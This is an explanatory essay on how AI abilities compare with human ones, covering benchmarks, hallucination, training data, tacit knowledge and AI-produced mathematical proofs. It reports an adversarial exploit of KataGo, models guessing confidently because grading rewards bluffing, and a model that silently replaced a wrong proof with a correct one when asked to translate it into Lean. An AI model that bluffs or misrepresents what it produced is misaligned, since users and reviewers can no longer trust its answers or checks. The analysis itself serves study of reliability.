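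KataGo can still fairly be called better than people at Go. Nobody has trained an opponent on an enormous number of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and such an opponent might well find strange weaknesses too. But a champion who lost a ring of stones this way would probably be on guard in the next game. KataGo's weights don't change during play, so it lost more than a thousand games in a row.

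### Why exams work better on people

Exams, like psychologists' tests, can predict abilities they don't directly measure because human abilities correlate. Professions can also compare candidates' marks with their later careers and change an exam that predicts badly, but that evidence also comes from people.

The bar exam, an example the University of Sydney (2026) also uses, leaves out many abilities that a lawyer needs. A person who passes can almost certainly also notice that a client is upset and remember what the client said the day before. The exam has never had to test these abilities because practically every candidate had them. An AI system that passes may lack them, just as a chart that estimates children's ages from their height would badly misjudge the age of a horse.

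Failure at one task is also weaker evidence about other tasks for an AI system than for a person. If a law graduate could not count the mugs in a photograph, we would suspect that something was seriously wrong and hesitate to trust their legal work. A language model may fail to count the mugs and still write an excellent contract. People assume that a model's abilities are correlated the way a human's are when they share screenshots of silly mistakes as proof that it has no intelligence, or treat an exam pass as proof that it does.

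A model that does well on a harder exam has shown more expertise, but still only at answering exam questions. One such exam, Humanity's Last Exam, was released in early 2025 and has 2,500 questions at the frontier of academic knowledge, written by nearly 1,000 experts. According to the University of Sydney, the organizers rejected any question that a leading AI model could already answer, which is why models at first did much worse on it than on popular tests, where they scored above 90%.

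### What people find easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, while nobody could get them to see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, so these skills feel effortless to us, however much computation they require. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and we find it hard partly because we aren't very good at it.

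Moravec's paradox is a tendency with exceptions. Machines now recognize faces and transcribe speech very well, and people find both easy. The pattern also stands out partly because people are less likely to discuss tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as alphabetizing a list, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's wars.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) named the modern version of this unevenness the "jagged technological frontier" in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as generating ideas for a new product, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. On a business problem chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but as in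 the experiment, how hard a task seems to a person is still a poor guide to whether a model can do it.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports that AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yet the best model could read an analogue clock correctly only about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Reading a clock means telling the hour hand from the minute hand and judging both angles, and a model that receives an image as a grid of small patches may well lose such fine spatial relations. Olympiad problems, by contrast, can usually be stated entirely in text.

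The clock result predates GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may have improved on it. The closest recent evidence comes from a different test, Humanity's First Exam, in which the best model answered 97.8% of simple prompts correctly. More than half of the prompts included images, so even if every mistake had been on an image prompt, the model would still have answered about 96% of those correctly. The 50% success rate on clocks therefore looks out of date as a measure of simple vision in general. This doesn't show that the gap on clocks has closed, because a model can be good at most visual tasks and still bad at reading clocks.

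### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind released the benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It measures how consistently a model can do things that most people find easy, whereas most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of a seed question and three close variants. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

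Kelly and colleagues collected AI models' mistakes that people had shared on social media and sorted them into basic skills such as counting, simple arithmetic and following strict instructions. They then wrote new questions for each skill. Each seed question had to be simple to explain, easy for a non-expert, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

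A model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. A more lenient measure requires only at least one success in four attempts. Comparing the two helps show whether a model lacks an ability or has it but uses it inconsistently.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for individual models, which had no access to web search or code.

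| Model | Families solved every time |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

According to Kelly and colleagues, the top five models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their 100% score on the lenient measure shows that they could solve every family, but not consistently, since on average they solved only 85.8% of families every time. Across all 18 models, the lenient and every-time scores differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

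Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026) breaks this figure down in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reporting that 31% of wrong answers involved a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounted objects. These shares partly reflect the make-up of the test, since 316 of the 544 prompts contain images, but an image prompt still produced at least twice as many errors, on average, as a text prompt. Kelly and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helped far less with vision than with text and symbols. More reasoning may not help much once a model has misread a picture.

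The human comparison is incomplete. Faisal reports that at least three out of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so on more than a third of the questions, one of the four was wrong. The best models' single-attempt scores are higher than 90.8%, although they cover the variants as well as the seeds. This is more surprising because a question was included only if most raters got it right and at least one model got it wrong.

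Faisal doesn't report how often a person would answer all 16 questions in a family correctly. If people had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably much higher, because a person who understands a question once will usually understand it again. But without measuring it, we can't tell whether Astra's 92.4% is above or below the human level. The exam shows that models make elementary mistakes, but not whether they make more of them than people do.

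The test also can't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use, because its questions were found by searching for mistakes. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports that frontier models made significant progress on the test within six months. Google is now offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find everyday questions that models still get wrong. If each new edition collects the latest failures, models will keep looking bad at easy questions as long as people can find some that they fail.

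### How small errors add up

A system that gets 98% of individual answers right can still often fail a task that requires many correct answers. If the errors are independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row is 0.98^16, or about 72%, and the chance of 35 in a row is below one half. Rojas uses this kind of reasoning to warn that an agent with a 96% to 98% success rate at each step could fail most tasks with many steps.

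Astra solved many more families than this calculation predicts. If its errors were independent, its single-attempt score of 97.8% would mean solving about 70% of the 136 families every time, leaving about 41 unsolved. It actually solved 92.4% every time, leaving only about 10, so its errors must be clustered. Overall, 2.2% of its answers were wrong, but within the families it failed, nearly 30% must have been wrong.

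When a system's errors cluster in a few kinds of question, most users will have no trouble, but a user whose work consists of those kinds will run into many errors and can't tell this in advance from a high average score. KataGo is an extreme case, because nearly all of its known weakness was in one type of position and an opponent could steer the game there. People trying to get fraudulent payments past a screening system likewise have a strong incentive to look for such a cluster.

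The calculation for long tasks is also too pessimistic because it treats every error as final. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, see that it crashes and correct the line. People also correct their mistakes as they work. Reliability at single steps therefore matters most where nobody checks the result or where a mistake is hard to undo.

### How far the comparison with Go holds

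One objection is that a language model, unlike a Go program such as KataGo, does well in many fields with a single set of weights. KataGo could not take Humanity's First Exam, whose simple questions covered 20 different skills, but the top language models answered nearly all of those questions correctly on a single attempt.

This reply is largely right, and it undermines the use of chess and Go as a model for today's systems. The correlations Krakauer found between benchmark scores also support it, although they may come from training for many fields at once rather than from a single general ability.

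The difference matters on tasks that no one trained for. A thousand narrow programs combined into one product would look versatile but would be useless for the thousand-and-first task. Language models are clearly better than such a collection, since Astra could work out the goals of games it had not seen before. But their abilities are also clearly more uneven than people's, which at least follow a pattern that other people know from experience.

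The sceptic's first premise is therefore true, but it holds less strongly for language models, especially when the new task is similar to those already tested. A model's success in chemistry exams is reasonable evidence that it will do well in biology exams, much weaker evidence that it can count the mugs in a photograph, and hardly any evidence that it could run a laboratory for six months.

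## What does very broad knowledge give a system, and what does it leave out?

A single language model can pass exams in chemistry, biology, law and music history, and no person could pass them all. People who think AI has already surpassed humans often cite this breadth. Sceptics reply that breadth isn't enough, since an encyclopaedia also covers many subjects.

### How broad the knowledge is

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a search engine would help little. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with unrestricted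 web access. Random guessing among the four options would average 25%.

Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. In April 2026, CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Gemini 3 Pro first with 91.9% and GPT-5 seventh with 89%, a gap of about six questions.

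The best models score higher than both groups of experts in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's data, who scored 70% and 81% on Diamond. This is a fairer comparison than CodeSOTA's, which uses the specialists' 65% on all 448 questions.

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam cover more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms end in a consonant, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to stump the leading models, and the roughly 13,000 questions that succeeded went on to human reviewers.

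GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the final questions on *Humanity's Last Exam* correctly, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, answered 8%. Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, but it took somewhat longer. In February 2026, the paper *Watson & Holmes* still gave the top score as about 38%. By August, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam in November was 54.8%.

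A score of 55% is hard to judge because Phan and colleagues give no human score and the answer key is uncertain. When they had experts check a sample of questions, the estimated rate of disagreement with the key was 15.4%. The rate was about 18% for a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. A perfect system might therefore score well below 100%.

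Still, no individual would come close to 55%. A specialist who answered every question in one typical subject correctly and guessed at the multiple-choice questions in all the others would probably score below 10%, because only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice and each of those has at least five options. A mathematician might do better, because the exam emphasizes mathematics.

The comparison with an encyclopaedia fails for a similar reason. People from outside the field who answered GPQA's questions could search the whole web, yet they scored only nine percentage points above chance. Access to the text alone therefore doesn't explain how a model answers nine out of ten of the Diamond questions.

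### Four abilities called knowledge

Suppose a doctor has learned that a certain drug is dangerous in pregnancy. To help her patients, she also has to recall this when someone mentions pregnancy, not only when someone names the drug. She has to notice when she is unsure about a similar drug, and look it up. And she has to apply what she knows to the patient in front of her, who may not have mentioned that she is pregnant.

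We say that such a doctor "knows" about the drug, and with people that one word is usually enough. But storing a fact, retrieving it, applying it and recognizing the limits of one's knowledge are different abilities, and a language model can have some of them without the others.

The best-known failure of retrieval is the "reversal curse", which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They gave language models extra training on facts about fictitious celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so the models could not have seen the facts before. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that a model that had learned such a fact in one direction did no better than chance in the other, so when given the film, it was no more likely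 to produce Barrington's name than random words.

Training to predict the next token explains this quite well. When the name comes before the film in the text, the model learns to produce the film from the name, but nothing trains it to produce the name from the film. The problem rarely shows with famous people, because the web mentions them in both orders. But most facts are obscure, so Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse would persist even if a model were trained on the entire internet.

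One remedy was to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that the type of training matters too. On one reversed task, GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text, got about 80% right, while Llama, an ordinary next-token model, got 0%. A modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

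So the reversal curse is specific to one way of training neural networks. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used much weaker models, so they don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would fail in the same way. Even the older models could usually reverse a fact if the sentence stating it was in their input, so the problem is less serious for a system that can search.

### Why models state falsehoods

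A model that lacks a fact often makes one up, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can be used for this, because it assigns each statement a probability, and statements above a certain threshold can be counted as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods. Roughly, its rate of false statements is at least twice its rate of sorting errors. Nothing about the date 3 July marks it as a wrong birthday, so a model cannot sort birthdays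 it has never seen, and it will get them wrong when it generates them.

How many such facts are there? Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much of the world a sample has missed, which is to count the things that appear in it exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will probably be new. The bound for arbitrary facts of this kind is

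error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the number of wrong answers each question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, statements to which it gives a 70% probability are true 70% of the time. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract only about two percentage points. A well-calibrated model would then get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

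This result does not make hallucination inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The bound applies to models straight after pretraining, which keeps δ small, and only to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. It does not cover facts that can be inferred, such as the properties a chemist can often work out for a compound she has never read about.

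*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory would have counted a correct new discovery as a hallucination. That version counted a statement as a fact only if it belonged to the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it made a statement that was not in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper can avoid this problem by counting only plausible falsehoods as errors.

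Some errors don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, and a web search would not have helped. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### What guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. A developer who wants to rank higher on a leaderboard should therefore want the model to guess.

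If a wrong answer loses k points, the guess earns 0.2 − 0.8k points on average. That is zero when k is 0.25, so with any larger penalty the model scores higher on average by abstaining. More generally, an examiner who wants answers only from models that are more than t confident should set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is one point for 50% confidence and nine for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions, so that it can be used to decide whether to guess.

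"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". Most human exams have the same flaw, though people also learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences.

This account is plausible, but it is based on incentives, and the paper does not measure how much hallucination the grading causes. Grading can't be the only cause, because models whose developers all compete on the same leaderboards differ greatly in how often they present guesses as fact.

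### Right, wrong and unanswered

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong guesses, with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Partly right answers and abstentions count as zero.

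At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, with 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions instead of declining them. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, but it scored only 4.8. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 by net score.

Results have improved a great deal since then. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with a net score of 44. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. The two models below led the new version, one on accuracy and the other on net score. Their accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), and the other figures are calculated from those.

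| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 58.5% | about 4.5% | about 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has stored more facts than Gemini 4 Carbon, or at least produces more of them, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 is more useful if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is clearly not the case for someone checking drug doses.

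Memorized test questions probably don't explain these scores. Across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions differed by an average of 0.2 points. Scale Labs also keeps a secret set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam but doesn't report scores on it, so readers can't make the same comparison for that exam.

Scale Labs measures calibration by asking models how confident they are in each answer and comparing that with how often they are right. The typical gap was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o, which got almost everything wrong while expressing high confidence. The gap is 39 points for the top-scoring model, which got 54.8%, and 20 points for the runner-up, which got 46.5%. That is a big improvement, but stated confidence that is typically off by 39 points is still hard to rely on.

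### What follows from broad recall

The sceptic is right that broad recall does not guarantee general capability. When Jackson and colleagues compared net scores with a general index of ability, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, beat several newer ones on factual reliability although it was behind them on general tasks. Other models had the opposite profile.

Exams also leave out much of what it takes to apply knowledge. GPQA tests more than memory, since its questions require several steps of reasoning. But an exam question names the subject and supplies the relevant details, while the doctor has to work out both. Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions because a computer could not grade them reliably. Phan and colleagues themselves say that a high score would not on its own suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently.

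Recall still matters. The GPQA outsiders were clever, had plenty of time and could look anything up, yet they scored 31 points below the specialists. Part of that gap must come from the specialists' practised judgement, but a large part surely comes from what they knew. Even searching takes knowledge. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that has to understand an acronym before it can look up anything useful about it. Similarly, a doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't think to search for it.

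Breadth helps most when nobody knows in advance which field a problem belongs to. A patient's rash may need a dermatologist, an immunologist or someone who knows about industrial solvents, and a person who knows only one of these fields has to guess whom to ask. A model with knowledge of all three can at least suggest a solvent as the cause, as long as someone mentions where the patient works.

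## Is AI knowledge limited to documented public information?

The second premise of the sceptics' argument is that AI knowledge is limited to documented, public information. They generalize from cases like a patient's workplace, which is unlikely to appear on any website, so a model giving medical advice has this information only if someone provides it. The premise combines two claims, that the information is documented and that it is public. Medical records are documented but not public, and what an experienced nurse notices about a patient's breathing may be neither.

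### Where the data comes from

In 2020, it was nearly true that AI knowledge was limited to documented public information. OpenAI reported that year that 60% of the training mix for its model GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia.

OpenAI has published no breakdown of the training data for its recent flagship models. The GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's training and safety tests, lists only public internet data, data from partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, is similar. Neither company gives amounts. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but mostly in broad categories.

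| Source | Did it exist as a record beforehand? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed archives and scanned books | Yes | Partly, often for a fee |
| Work by paid experts | No, they produce it for training | No |
| Conversations with users | No, users create it as they type | No |
| Synthetic data, which models generate | No | Rarely |
| Attempts during reinforcement learning | No | No |
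| Search and other tools during use | Sometimes | Sometimes |

According to a US court ruling of June 2025, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. These books are public only in the loose sense that anyone else could have bought them, so they slightly weaken the claim that AI knowledge is limited to documented public information.

Work by paid experts is a bigger problem for the premise that AI knowledge is limited to documented public information. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models as training material. Much of what a junior banker learns about building such a model never leaves the bank. The knowledge did become documented once the bankers wrote it down, but if that counts, the premise excludes only what nobody can record, which is far less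 than everything that isn't on the web.

Conversations with users can also contain unpublished work. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, spent almost a year on problems related to the Navier–Stokes equations and put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that it had not seen their work, but "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI called this unlikely and said the proofs differ significantly. Willison complains that he still doesn't know what companies mean when they say they use his data to improve a model, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much private knowledge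 their models acquire this way.

Synthetic data can help a model get beyond the public record, even though it comes from a model that learned from that record, because developers can check it before using it. If a model writes a hundred programs and only the three that pass their tests go into the training set, the set contains something the model did not reliably know before. But The Conversation warns that synthetic data could create an echo chamber in which models amplify each other's errors. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that when each generation of models was trained on the previous one's output, rare cases disappeared first and the text eventually turned into nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that the collapse did not occur if the synthetic data was added to the original data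 instead of replacing it.

Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, without showing it any human-written solutions at that stage, and its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Researchers dispute how much of this ability was new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that models without such training solved at least as many problems if they were allowed enough attempts. On this view, the training mainly made models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally.

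The AI systems people now use are not limited to documented public information, because they can read new material beyond their training data while they work. A company can connect a model to its private email, contracts and customer database, though what a system can access depends on what its owner connects it to. A model that can run programs can also produce results nobody has recorded.

### Knowing more than we can tell

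Even so, a sceptic can point out that these sources are still records, while much of what people know has never been recorded. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that we can recognize a face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot.

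Machines can acquire some tacit knowledge, as Polanyi's own example of recognizing a face shows. Nobody managed to write down the rules for doing it, but machines learned it from millions of photographs labelled with names. Although people could not state what they knew, they could produce examples of its results, and those were enough. So whether a machine can acquire a piece of tacit knowledge depends largely on whether using that knowledge leaves traces the machine can learn from.

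In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what people could put into words but don't, because they are keeping it secret, assume everyone knows it, or don't realize it matters. Somatic knowledge is in the body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi worked out a formula for balancing, but a beginner who memorized it would still fall off. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in it. Cycling in traffic requires collective knowledge, because a cyclist has to judge what a driver's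 glance or hesitation means, which differs between cities.

Collins thinks machines could in principle have somatic knowledge, since a robot can balance on a bicycle. He considers collective knowledge the real obstacle, because a machine doesn't take part in social life. Language models make this argument less convincing than it was in 2010. They can usually tell whether a joke would be out of place in a letter of condolence, though hardly anyone writes down rules for that. Text contains an enormous number of traces of social life, but far fewer of how drivers glance at cyclists.

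In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never run an economy well because so much depends on ordinary facts, which he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half-empty. The shipper could easily tell someone this, but such knowledge is scattered among many people, and by next week it will be useless.

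### What a bakery knows

Suppose an AI system takes over managing a small bakery. Much of the knowledge it lacks could be written down, but nobody has done so because everybody who works there already has it. For example, the oven runs hot at the back, the flour usually arrives late on Thursdays, and the café on the corner will take yesterday's rolls at half price. An afternoon of questions would capture many of these facts, but a newcomer might not think to ask about the oven until a tray of rolls had burned.

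Other missing facts are private, such as the staff's wages, the discount from the flour supplier and the café's unpaid bills. They are in the accounts, so the owner only has to give the system access.

Bodily skill is harder to put into words. A baker stops kneading when the dough feels right, and a description such as "smooth and elastic" helps mainly those who have felt it before. In the 1980s, when the Japanese company Matsushita was struggling to design a home bread machine, one of its software developers, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with a hotel's head baker. She noticed that he stretched the dough in a distinctive way, and the engineers added ribs inside the machine to imitate it. The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka made this a famous example of turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. *The Bread-Making Machine* (Ribeiro and Collins, 2007) disputes this, arguing that the machine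 doesn't contain the baker's skill because it works only when its users do what it cannot, such as measuring the ingredients and judging the loaf.

Both sides seem partly right. The machine makes acceptable bread without anyone kneading it, so it replaced some of the baker's skill, but not the ability to notice that today's flour is damper than yesterday's. An AI system that only sends and receives text can't detect this either, though it could if it had humidity sensors and learned what their readings mean for the dough.

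It is less clear how much missing local knowledge matters to whether AI can surpass people. A master baker from another town wouldn't know on her first morning that the oven runs hot or that the supplier offers a discount, and nobody would think less of her abilities for that. But she would already have the feel for dough, and she would learn the rest within a few weeks. Missing local facts therefore count against an AI system mainly if it can't learn them on the job.

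### Languages that few people write

The missing knowledge may also belong to a whole community. According to The Conversation, only a few hundred languages appear consistently on the internet, and far fewer have much high-quality, machine-readable text. *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (Cámara-Leret and Bascompte, 2021) examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants among speakers of 236 Indigenous languages and found that more than 75% were known in only one language. The study could count only uses that researchers had already recorded, so presumably many more are not mentioned in any text.

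AI systems can make up for some gaps in their knowledge of languages. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a dictionary and some example sentences of Kalamang, a New Guinean language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But a linguist had to write the grammar first, and a grammar doesn't record what Kalamang speakers know about fishing. Lacking such knowledge is a serious gap when AI is compared with humanity as a whole, but it hardly matters when AI is compared with a single well-educated adult.

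### Troubleshooting on paper and at the bench

Laboratory work relies heavily on tacit knowledge, and researchers have tested AI on it. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) consists of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. The questions were meant to test knowledge that specialists pick up through experience and that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

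This suggests that much of what specialists regard as tacit is what Collins would call relational knowledge, meaning that they could put it into words. Enough of them have done so in scattered remarks that models have pieced it together.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. About four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The trial therefore gives no sign that models helped people finish, but it can't rule out a useful effect. On individual tasks, the group with models did slightly better on four out of five, and a pooled estimate put their chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the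 other group. The uncertainty range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest handicap and a large benefit.

The two results are compatible. A written question already describes the problem, because its writer has noticed what matters and left out the rest. A novice at the bench may not notice that anything is wrong, or may describe it so badly that even an expert could not help over the phone. Even good advice only helps if the novice carries it out correctly. The test also compares a model with experts, whereas the trial compares novices who have a model with novices who don't.

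The trial used models from mid-2025. Better models might ask better questions or get more information from a photograph, but they still would not make anyone's hands steadier. A robot might remove the need for a person's steady hands, but neither study tested one.

### Learning what no record contains

An AI system can know more than people put into it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, started with the rules of chess and no human games, and learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six.

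Some of what AlphaZero learned about chess was new to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its network for patterns missing from human games and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. All four then did better on other positions of the same kind, so people were able to learn some of AlphaZero's tacit knowledge.

Language models can also work out facts that their training data never states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". No single distance identifies the city, but the trained model could say that it was Paris and answer questions such as what people there like to eat. It did this without seeing the distances again or reasoning step by step. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models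 and with complicated patterns, but it shows that a model can still learn a fact after every statement of it has been removed from the training data.

### New mathematics

Identifying which city is Paris is a modest achievement because people already knew the answer. Mathematics is a harder test, since it has famous questions that nobody has been able to answer.

One early claim of success proved embarrassingly wrong. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, marks one as "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. This was useful, but it was what one would expect of a system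 that knows only the public record.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points on a plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this result as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

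The much more famous Navier–Stokes problem is whether, under equations engineers use every day, a smoothly flowing fluid in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can occur. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that around 10,000 agents worked on it at once, exchanging ideas, running code and using stored material from the web. They found the solution in about 88 hours, and Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

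NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its dense 166 pages. The written proof and the Lean code also use different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found a step where the written proof controls a quantity with four extra derivatives, while the code needs five and uses a different calculation. When they asked Astra to translate into Lean a short proof that factorized x³ − x² − x + 1 wrongly, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. A successful check in Lean therefore shows that a theorem is true, but not that the written argument for it is sound. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

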